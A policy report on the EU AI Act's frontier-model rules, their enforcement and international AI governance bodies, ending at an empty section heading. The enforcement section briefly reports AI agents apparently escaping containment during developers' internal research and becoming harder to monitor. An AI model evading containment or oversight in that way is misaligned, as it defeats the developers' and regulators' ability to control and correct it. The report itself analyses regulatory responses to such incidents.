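The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the main example of governments making AI safety rules in one place. It covers all 27 EU countries, which together have about 450 million people. A developer might give up selling in Illinois to escape a strict rule, but giving up a market that large, with one law across all of it, would be much harder.

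### What the Act centralises

The Act is an EU regulation, so it applies in every member country without national legislation. The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers meet, both had to approve it. The Council can pass such a law with the support of at least 55% of countries, representing at least 65% of the population, so no single government could veto it. The Act also stops countries from adding their own restrictions on most of what it covers.

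Enforcement is less centralised. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes it as divided between the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. Private standards bodies are also involved.

| Who decides | What they control |
|---|---|
| AI Office | General-purpose models, AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines |
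| National authorities | Most other AI systems |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | AI that EU institutions use |
| CEN and CENELEC, two private standards bodies | Technical standards that companies can follow to show that high-risk systems comply |

The AI Office supervises ChatGPT as well as OpenAI's models, because the same company makes both. If a French firm builds a recruitment tool on one of those models, a French authority supervises the tool. National authorities also supervise some systems that the AI Office would otherwise oversee, including those for border control, law enforcement and the courts, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

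For frontier models, the AI Act is highly centralised. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, contrasts this with the EU's data protection law, where enforcement falls to 27 national authorities, some of them short of staff. Under that law, the authority in the country where a company has its European base usually leads any case against it, and for many American technology companies that country is Ireland. Under the AI Act, a developer can't choose its supervisor by choosing where to put its European base.

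### Outside testing, from proposal to enforcement

The rules for general-purpose models took more than five years to go from proposal to enforcement. The duty to have outsiders test a model shows how much the rules changed during that time.

| Date | Step | What it meant for outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | No duties for general-purpose models |
| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | Developers must test, and independent experts are one suggested method |
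| November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy oppose binding rules for these models | Codes of conduct would replace legal duties |
| December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach a deal | Developers must evaluate models with systemic risk |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | The preamble accepts internal or external testing |
| July 2025 | Experts publish the Code of Practice | Signatories must use outside evaluators, with two exceptions |
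| August 2025 | Duties begin for new models | The Commission cannot yet enforce them |
| August 2026 | Enforcement begins | The AI Office asks developers how they use outside experts |

Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the explanatory site artificialintelligenceact.eu.

California took about two years from the introduction of SB 1047 to SB 53 taking effect. Comparing this with the EU's timeline slightly favours California, because the EU began before most people had heard of chatbots like ChatGPT and had to add general-purpose models halfway through the process. Even so, having a single venue does not seem to have made the EU fast.

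The Act requires developers of very capable models to carry out evaluations that reflect the state of the art, including attempts to make the model misbehave, but only the Code specifically calls for external evaluators. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, went further in Lisbon, saying that the Act itself obliges these developers to have external experts test their models, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports. A developer that hasn't signed the Code could argue that good internal testing is enough, though the Commission might reply that the state of the art now includes external evaluation.

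### Writing the Code of Practice

The Act left the details to a code because the standards that would normally supply them did not exist. Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). They wrote several drafts, with comments from about a thousand participants, including developers, academics, businesses that use the models and civil society groups. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that developers got their own workshops with the experts while most other participants had less access.

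The final version came out on 10 July 2025, almost ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties began. Its safety chapter asks a developer to:

1. write a framework that sets out how it will judge risks and which levels of risk it considers unacceptable;
2. identify the risks of each model, always including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation;
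3. evaluate the model and estimate those risks;
4. hold the model back, or add safeguards, if the risks are too high;
5. send the AI Office a report on the model around the time of release;
6. keep monitoring the model and report serious incidents.

Outside evaluators have to take part in the third step unless the new model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the developer looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The second exception could matter a lot while few organisations can test frontier models.

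The chapter is stricter than SB 53, mainly because a regulator receives the developer's reasoning about each model and can question it. Like SB 53, though, it lets developers propose their own limits on acceptable risk, so two companies could follow the same steps and reach different decisions about equally dangerous models.

### Who signed it

Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a provider signs. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers that don't sign must show compliance by other means. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code.

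| Developer | What it signed | Public objections |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI | All three chapters | Varied |
| Google | All three chapters | Warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences |
| xAI | Safety and security only | Called the copyright rules "clearly over-reach" |
| Meta | None | Said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act |

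DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers whose open models Europeans can download, are not on the list either.

The xAI case suggests that writing separate chapters has an advantage. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI called the non-safety parts of the rules profoundly harmful to innovation. If the experts had written a single code that companies had to accept or reject as a whole, xAI might well have refused the safety rules to avoid the copyright ones.

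Companies also had practical reasons to sign the code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta refused to sign and still sells its products in Europe, so the Trump administration overstated the pressure when it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. However, the code is less voluntary than a promise with no law behind it.

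### Enforcement so far

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself and require changes. In extreme cases it can take a model off the market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, at more than €9 billion.

The first formal requests for information went out later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably the better one, because he is a lawyer who represents model providers.

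Virkkunen confirmed that developers of some of the most advanced models received one set of requests, which asked about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. A year after the duty began, these companies seemed not to be complying with one of its simplest parts.

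At first, the requests did not concern the Hugging Face breach or the similar incidents that Anthropic disclosed. Pressure over these incidents grew in the autumn. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Virkkunen said in November that the AI Office had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents, though Bloomberg's sources said it had done so in October.

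She told journalists that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies didn't always know what their agents were doing. A centralised duty to report can't reveal an incident that the developer has missed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

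Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings to open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies, and it had not fined anyone under these rules.

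Even if proceedings began in January, a fine would probably be years away. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, against X in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. At the same pace, an AI case would end around the start of 2029, when the models involved would be long out of date. An order to change a testing practice could matter more than a fine, and the AI Office can also make a developer's promises legally binding.

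Staffing may be the biggest constraint. Christoph describes the unit responsible for the riskiest models as small and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain and other groups have since told EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check those claims. The Commission has exclusive powers over these models, so if it lacks the staff to check the claims, no other regulator in the EU can do it instead.

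### What businesses and other groups wanted

Long before the Act had any rules for frontier models, the Commission asked the public what an AI law should contain. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith analysed 505 responses to that 2020 consultation from organisations in the EU, about 40% of them businesses. Respondents rated six concerns about AI, such as danger to safety, and the importance of six mandatory requirements, such as human oversight, from 1 to 5. The estimated averages were:

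| Respondents | Concern about AI | Importance of mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses and their associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Technology companies averaged 4.06 on mandatory requirements and other businesses 4.22, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

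Respondents to the consultation could easily call a requirement important before anyone had said what it would cost, and their written comments differed more sharply. A migrants' rights group wanted a "trusted external actor" to check compliance. The European branch of CCIA, the technology association that later fought American state laws, warned that strict liability would discourage innovation. The consultation also took place more than two years before ChatGPT, so it isn't evidence of views on duties for frontier developers.

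### One amendment for 27 countries

Business opposition grew as the deadlines approached. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. They wanted it to cover both general-purpose models and "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety functions in products. Sweden's prime minister had also called for a pause, and France and Germany backed a delay to the high-risk rules that November.

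The Commission refused to pause the duties on general-purpose models, which began on schedule, but it agreed to delay those on high-risk systems. It proposed the delay on 19 November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament and Council reached a provisional deal in May 2026 and held final votes in June, according to Digital Policy Alert. The proposal became law on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to start.

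| High-risk duties | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months |
| Safety components of regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months |

The official reason, given in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final Omnibus, was that technical standards and guidance were late and national authorities were slow to be created. For example, the Act requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and a standard would explain how to measure it. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies. Without one, it has to guess how to comply, and authorities in different countries may disagree with its guess.

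The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in 2023 to write the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Their committees work by consensus among experts, many of whom come from industry, so companies that dislike a rule can help delay it, even unintentionally, by disagreeing about a standard. Bad faith isn't needed to explain the delay, since nobody had written standards like these before. But the delay gave opponents of the duties a much better argument than they had in 2023.

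Missing standards were a real problem but perhaps did not justify so long a delay. The Act let the Commission write its own specifications if the standards bodies failed, and those were late too. Civil society groups opposed the Omnibus as a retreat from fundamental rights. The Commission proposed tying the start of the duties to the readiness of standards, with final deadlines in case the standards were late. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, so companies gain less from further delays to the standards.

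The Omnibus was partly deregulation, but it left the duties on frontier models in place, gave the AI Office more systems to supervise and banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover. But the Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code of Practice through a formal legal act, which could have given the Code validity across the EU.

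The same procedure could postpone the frontier duties. Suppose that five countries each have a testing rule and a 40% chance of postponing it. If they decide independently, an average of three rules stay on schedule, and the chance that all five are postponed is about 1%. If one body decides for all five with the same 40% chance, the average is still three, but the chance that all five are postponed is 40%. When one country's test makes a model safer everywhere, the chance that every rule is postponed matters more than the average. A single venue also gives companies and foreign governments one place to concentrate their pressure.

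But few of the 27 countries would have written strict rules for frontier models on their own. France, Germany and Italy, the EU's three largest economies, tried to keep binding rules for these models out of the AI Act. Without a common law, there would probably have been few such rules to postpone.

### When developers apply EU rules elsewhere

The Act would matter far more if developers followed it worldwide. Anu Bradford, a law professor, named this the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and set out five conditions for it, which she developed in a 2020 book:

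- *Market size*: companies would lose too much by leaving.
- *Regulatory capacity*: officials have the expertise and powers to enforce the rules.
- *Strict rules*: the EU demands more than other places do.
- *Inelastic targets*: whatever the rule depends on, such as where consumers live, can't easily move.
- *Non-divisibility*: a single version of the product for the world is cheaper than separate ones.

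The first, third and fourth conditions mostly hold for frontier AI. The EU's regulatory capacity is doubtful while the AI Office is small. Whether a company can divide its product depends on the duty it has to meet.

David Vogel described an older version of the idea, the California effect, in *Trading Up* (1995). California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States. Carmakers built cars to meet them, and since 1977 federal law has let other states adopt the same limits. Companies that have already paid to comply may support strict rules elsewhere, because their rivals would then have to pay too.

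A developer deciding whether to apply the strict rule outside the EU compares the extra cost of doing so, including any sales lost there, with the cost of making a second version. If applying the rule abroad costs an extra 15 and a second version costs 20, the developer saves 5 by applying the rule everywhere. If the second version costs only 5, the developer saves 10 by using the strict version only in Europe.

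Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, so when a rule affects training, making a separate version for Europe is expensive too. Changing how a finished model behaves for users in one region can require little more than changing a setting. This difference is the main reason to expect duties on training to have more effect outside Europe than duties on deployment. The following figures are invented to illustrate a real pattern.

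| What the rule requires | Extra cost of applying it abroad | Cost of a second version | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove dangerous material from the training data | 15 | 20 | One model everywhere |
| Block certain answers to users | 15 | 5 | Blocked only in the EU |
| Train the model without a profitable ability | 30 | 20 | A separate European model |
| Finish an evaluation before release | 15 | 1 | A later launch in the EU |

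The third row shows a limit of the argument. If a training rule is costly enough, a developer may find it worthwhile to pay for a second training run or to leave the EU. The last row shows that a developer can easily set different release dates for the EU and elsewhere, although the evaluation still helps people outside the EU if the developer uses the results to fix the model.

Developers' behaviour since 2025 only partly fits this. No large developer is known to have trained a separate frontier model for Europe, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each apply one safety framework to their models worldwide. But all three had such frameworks before the Code existed, and California has required them to publish one since January 2026. The EU may have made these frameworks more detailed or harder to abandon, but it would be wrong to credit the Act with all of them.

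Deployment rules have stayed more local, which fits the argument. After xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people, X announced in January 2026 that it would block some kinds of image only in countries where they were illegal. It applied another restriction to all users, perhaps because public anger meant that leaving it out would have hurt the company in any country.

Some training rules have stayed local too. In May 2025 Meta began training AI on public posts by adults in the EU, who could object under European data protection law, but it did not offer Americans the same right. A company can sort training data by the author's country, though it can't easily divide a trained model by region. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it also kept the exclusion of people and companies based in the EU from its 2024 licence. So the useful distinction is probably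 between duties that apply to the whole model and those that a company can meet for Europeans alone.

The possible cases against OpenAI and Anthropic would test this on a duty that is almost impossible to apply only to Europeans. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but it also requires developers of the riskiest models to reduce risks that arise from development. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission takes that view and the EU's courts agree, a developer that wants to sell a model in Europe would have to contain it safely while testing it in California, and the same precautions would protect people outside Europe.

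## International AI governance without a central body

The EU can make one rule for 27 countries because their governments agreed to accept majority decisions. No world body has that power over AI. Instead, several international organisations, treaties and regular meetings deal with the subject. Their memberships overlap, and no single body has authority over them all. Political scientists call such a set of institutions a regime complex.

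### Why institutions overlap

Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term "regime complex" in a 2004 article on plant genetic resources, the seeds and genes that breeders use to develop crops. Governments had long treated these as the common heritage of humanity. A 1992 treaty on biodiversity then recognised each country's control over its own resources, and a 1994 trade agreement required WTO members to protect new plant varieties with patents or something similar. Neither agreement outranked the other, and Raustiala and Victor argued that a government unhappy with a rule in one body could press for a conflicting rule in another. Officials often had to sort out the conflict when they put the rules into practice, they argued.

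Robert Keohane and Victor were more favourable to regime complexes in a 2011 article on climate change. They argued that powerful countries were unlikely to build one strong institution because they wanted different things and were unsure whether others would keep expensive promises. A looser set of institutions let some of them cooperate on part of the problem without waiting for a deal on the rest, and it was easier to change as they learned more. But Keohane and Victor also thought that a badly connected regime complex can produce contradictory rules.

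International organisations already covered most of the subjects AI affects, and many added it to their existing work. Tallberg and colleagues give the example of the 1968 Vienna convention on road traffic, which governments amended in 2015 to allow for automated vehicles. Geith's *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex* maps how these arrangements developed between 2015 and 2024 along four dimensions: scale, diversity, density and hierarchy. Roughly, these are how many institutions there are, how much they differ, how closely they overlap and whether any outranks the rest. The mapping matters because two regime complexes of the same size can work very differently if the institutions in one defer to each other.

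Even counting AI policies is difficult. An OECD database listed more than 700 national initiatives from 60 countries and territories, over four times as many as the Council of Europe inventory that Tallberg and colleagues used. They wrote in 2023 that there was little systematic knowledge of what global AI rules contained, whose interests had shaped them or how well they managed AI's effects. Three years later, the UN's scientific panel on AI counted over 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines and found that hardly anyone had tested whether they work, according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026).

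### The AI bodies at the end of 2026

| Body | Who belongs | What it can require | Known effect on rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from all regions | Nothing, as it only assesses evidence | None known |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Nothing | None known |
| OECD | 38 mostly rich countries, though others can endorse its AI principles | Nothing binding on AI | Several laws use a definition close to its own |
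| G7 code of conduct (2023) | Seven rich democracies and the EU; developers can take part | Nothing, though developers can publish reports under it | Some developers publish reports |
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories, one of which has ratified | Binding duties once in force, without penalties | None known |
| AI summits | 28 countries and the EU in 2023, over 80 countries in 2026 | Nothing | Britain and the United States announced testing institutes around the first |
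| Network of AI safety and security institutes | Nine countries and the EU when it began in 2024 | Nothing, though members test models together | None known |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Open to all countries under China's 2025 proposal | No power over developers in the proposal | None known |
| US–China dialogue | Two countries | Nothing binding that either has published | None known |

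The OECD's definition of an AI system is probably the most widely copied work of any of these bodies. The EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe convention and California's SB 53 all use something close to it. A common definition makes laws easier to compare and obey, but it doesn't oblige a developer to do anything. The OECD also publishes developers' reports under the G7 code, and released about 20 in the first round in April 2025. Most of the large developers that took part already had safety policies to describe, so the reports are weak evidence that the code changed their behaviour.

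The first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, may have had some practical effect. The British and American governments each announced an institute to test advanced models, although the institutes need developers' consent to access them. Sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments at the next summit, in Seoul. Later summits attracted more countries and gave less attention to catastrophic risk. The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration in Paris in 2025, but the United States and China both endorsed a general one in New Delhi in 2026.

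The UN General Assembly appointed its scientific panel on AI in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The members serve three-year terms, and The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* describes them as independent of any government or company. They published a preliminary report on 1 July, days before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. One of its main points, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), was that by the time evidence about a risk is clear, it may be too late to act on it. The panel can reduce this problem by spreading information sooner, but it can't solve it because its role is scientific and not regulatory, as Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* points out.

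### A treaty that few have ratified

The only general AI treaty meant to be binding is sponsored by the Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU. Its members negotiated the treaty over two years with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Countries that join must assess AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law and take steps to reduce them. Mobile World Live's *Nations sign first legally binding AI treaty* reports that regulators may ban or suspend some uses.

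The Council of Europe's AI treaty opened for signature in September 2024. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* explains that it takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, from the EU, which is not a Council of Europe member. The treaty therefore still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from members.

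Signing a treaty brings a country some credit at once, while ratifying it can require a vote in parliament and new domestic laws. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the treaty "expressive hard law", meaning it has the form of binding law but so far works mainly as a signal. Signing still has some legal force, since signatories must not defeat a treaty's purpose while they decide whether to ratify it. Once the treaty is in force, a conference of its parties will interpret it and monitor how they apply it, but it won't be able to punish anyone.

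The treaty would probably change little for frontier developers even then. Each party can either apply the treaty's duties directly to private companies or address the risks from those companies in some other way. Norway chose direct application, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would meet its obligations on private companies through the AI Act, which already bound those companies.

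### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to the UN panel's report. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chairs the UN dialogue, says in allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* that frontier developers are "basically concentrated in two countries". An agreement between the two countries could therefore cover most of the industry.

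In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November. A hotline could help if, for example, American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company and Beijing had to decide whether it was under attack. But its value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers the call, as the investor Stephen Wu observes in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

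Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), is vaguer and says that Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on remote access to advanced chips.

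### Power and cost

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) compared a central AI body with fragmented governance by looking at the history of other international institutions. Of the six considerations they examined, two favour a central body, two count against it, and the effect of the other two depends on how governments design it.

The first advantage of a central body is power, and the paper's main example is trade. The WTO's rules carry so much weight that environmental negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Environmental treaties have no equivalent authority above them, and they have sometimes worked against each other. The treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and its members didn't agree to phase them down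 until 2016.

The WTO has since become a less convincing example. The United States blocked new appointments to its appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses a dispute can now prevent a final ruling by appealing to a body that has no judges. Cihon and colleagues wondered whether the central economic institutions had power of their own or merely reflected American power. Events at the WTO support the second explanation. In November 2026 Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so a world AI agency would probably begin without the American support that once made the WTO strong.

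A central body should also cost less to run and to take part in. Hundreds of environmental agreements have left governments paying for separate meetings, reports and secretariats, which is hardest on poor countries. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, while seven countries belonged to all of them. Cost explains only part of this absence, since groups like the G7 don't admit most countries. Countries can also share costs by negotiating as a bloc. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, previously represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations.

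### Speed and failure

Large negotiations tend to be slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to produce a 38% cut among 125 parties. Each percentage point took nearly eight times as long, although the later round also covered services and intellectual property, so the number of parties was not the only cause of delay. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force.

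The AI bodies created since 2020 fit this pattern, but the need for ratification seems to slow them more than the number of countries involved. The UN panel published its first report within a year of the resolution that created it, even though every UN member could vote on that resolution. The Council of Europe's treaty involved far fewer governments but was still not in force two years after it opened for signature. A world body that only gathers evidence could therefore be set up quickly, while one that inspects developers would probably need a treaty.

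Cihon and colleagues also worry that a central body would be brittle. Companies would have a single target to lobby, although large ones can afford to lobby many bodies at once. Cihon and colleagues mention accusations that drug companies had too much influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. The central body's mandate might not suit later risks, and here they mention the International Labour Organization's trouble reforming itself in the 1990s. A failed AI agency might also discourage governments from trying again. The journal version of the comparison, *Fragmentation and the Future*, applies these concerns to "high-level machine intelligence", machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

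Separate institutions can all fail at once if they depend on the same government, which limits the safety that fragmentation seems to offer over a central body. After Trump took office in 2025, the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration, removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute, and then voted against the UN panel. Several bodies therefore lost American support for the same reason within about a year. They all survived, so fragmentation did offer some protection, but only to institutions that could require very little.

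### Changing venues and working together

Governments also seek out the venues most likely to favour them, and powerful ones do it more successfully. In the dispute over patents and copyright, rich countries resisted action in a UN trade body where developing countries had more influence. They moved the subject first to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, where they got strong protection for their companies.

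Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, but the United States rejected it at the G7. Talks moved to the OECD, and in 2020 the proposal became the Global Partnership on AI, which the United States joined. The partnership carried out research and projects but had no power to regulate.

Cihon and colleagues point out that weaker players can sometimes gain from moving an issue to a different venue too. Campaigners frustrated with slow talks on landmines took the issue outside the usual UN forum and secured the Ottawa Treaty in 1997. It banned the weapons outright, but the United States, China and Russia never joined, and in 2025 five European countries that border Russia decided to leave. Opponents of autonomous weapons have considered the same route. The UN General Assembly took up the subject in 2023, yet by the end of 2025, after more than a decade of talks, governments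 had not agreed on a treaty. A strict agreement on frontier AI without the United States and China would not cover most developers.

Separate institutions can coordinate without a body above them. Many trade agreements came together under the WTO, but that took almost half a century. AI bodies have made a modest start by sharing the OECD's definition of AI and its format for reporting incidents. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, also leads the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park. His dual role should reduce contradictions between that report and the panel's, but governments still pay for both.

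Cihon and colleagues suggest watching whether institutions' rules conflict, whether the institutions work together and whether they fill gaps. So far AI bodies have done better at avoiding conflict and working together than at filling gaps. Their outputs rarely contradict each other, partly because most are so general, but none of the bodies can make a developer report an incident like the Hugging Face breach.

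### Strict rules or wide membership

An agreement is rarely both strict and widely accepted. Suppose each of fifty countries hosts 10 units of risk. If ten of them adopt a strict rule that removes 8 units in each country, the total falls by 80. If all fifty adopt a weak rule that removes 1 unit in each country, the total falls by only 50.

The result changes if the same 500 units are distributed like the world's AI computing power, with 75% in the United States, 15% in China and the rest spread evenly over 48 other countries. Computing power is only a rough guide to risk. The strict rule still removes 80% of a member's risk, and the weak rule removes 10%.

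| Where the risk is | Who adopts which rule | Units removed |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | Ten countries, strict | 80 |
| Spread evenly | All fifty, weak | 50 |
| Mostly in two countries | Ten others, strict | 8 |
| Mostly in two countries | All fifty, weak | 50 |
| Mostly in two countries | The United States and nine others, strict | 308 |
| Mostly in two countries | The United States and China only, strict | 360 |

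When the risk is so concentrated, which countries join an agreement matters much more than how many. A weak agreement that includes the United States and China reduces the risk more than a strict one that excludes them, and a strict agreement between just those two reduces it most.

Developers may also move risky work to countries outside the agreement. In the first example, if more than 37.5% of the risk that the ten countries remove reappears elsewhere, their strict rule becomes worse than the weak one. If the work is 50% more dangerous in its new location, the limit drops to 25%. A strict agreement between the United States and China could lose up to 86% of its effect in this way before the weak rule did better. That much work could hardly move soon, because the other countries have only a tenth of the computing power. But this protection would weaken if those countries built more data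 centres or developers learned to train dangerous models with much less computing power.

If governments were sure to get the weak rule but had to give it up to pursue a strict agreement between the two powers, the attempt would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above about 14%. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future, which could easily mean less than 14%. But governments may not have to choose, because a weak global agreement doesn't prevent the two powers from negotiating a stricter one.

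Climate policy shows how much countries may concede to bring in another member. Negotiators gave the 2015 Paris Agreement few legal obligations so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026, while the other members kept the weaker text. The Council of Europe's AI treaty followed a similar course. The United States pressed to leave private companies out of it, and the final text gave countries a choice on that point. The United States signed the treaty but did not ratify it.

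Some agreements have become stricter and gained members over time. About two dozen countries signed the ozone treaty in 1987. Nearly every country has since joined, and members have repeatedly tightened the limits. They also restricted trade in the banned chemicals with non-members, which gave those countries a reason to join and made it harder to move production there. In 1998 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued more generally that an institution will end up stricter if it starts with the most committed countries and admits others later. With AI, though, the most committed countries mostly don't host the frontier developers.

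### A world agency, a stronger network or a small club

Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith proposed an international AI organisation in 2018. The idea became better known in 2023, when OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most powerful AI would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Supporters think only inspectors could convince rival governments that the others are keeping to safety limits.

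The comparison with nuclear inspection has limits. Nuclear material is scarce and inspectors can weigh it, but anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it like any other file. The large chip clusters used for training would be easier to find and count than copies of a model. Cihon and colleagues think a central body could help if it had a narrow, coherent mandate and its members could revise it regularly. They think a badly designed body that becomes permanent would be worse than fragmentation.

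In a 2024 article, Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi argue that a new agency would face the same obstacles as existing bodies, namely competition between the great powers and gridlock in international institutions. They favour strengthening the existing regime complex by improving coordination and giving its members more capacity. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick reached a similar view for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, the same year. They expect different institutions to handle tasks such as scientific assessment, standards and security.

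Better coordination among existing bodies is the most realistic of the proposals, because governments are already doing much of it. It is also the easiest to agree to without changing anything, and it will not lead to audits if none of the bodies can require them. Advocates of a central agency can also reply that trade institutions took decades to come together, which may be too slow for AI.

A small club of countries could adopt stricter rules sooner. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a version that also tries to stop developers from moving to countries with weaker rules. An international organisation would certify countries whose regulation met its standards. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to them. Staying out would become expensive, as with the ozone treaty. The plan could work for a country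 that depends on imported chips. It would have less effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the best chips, and it would give China another reason to make its own.

Countries outside a club of the leading developers' governments have reasons to distrust it, since an accident could harm them too and the club could use safety as an excuse to keep them behind. Tammsaar reports that developing countries already fear they may never catch up. The UN panel could reduce that distrust by giving outsiders an independent view of the risks, since most governments can't assess the most capable models themselves. The United States and China would still decide whether outsiders could inspect their developers.

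## Why developers adopt or drop safety rules that no law imposes

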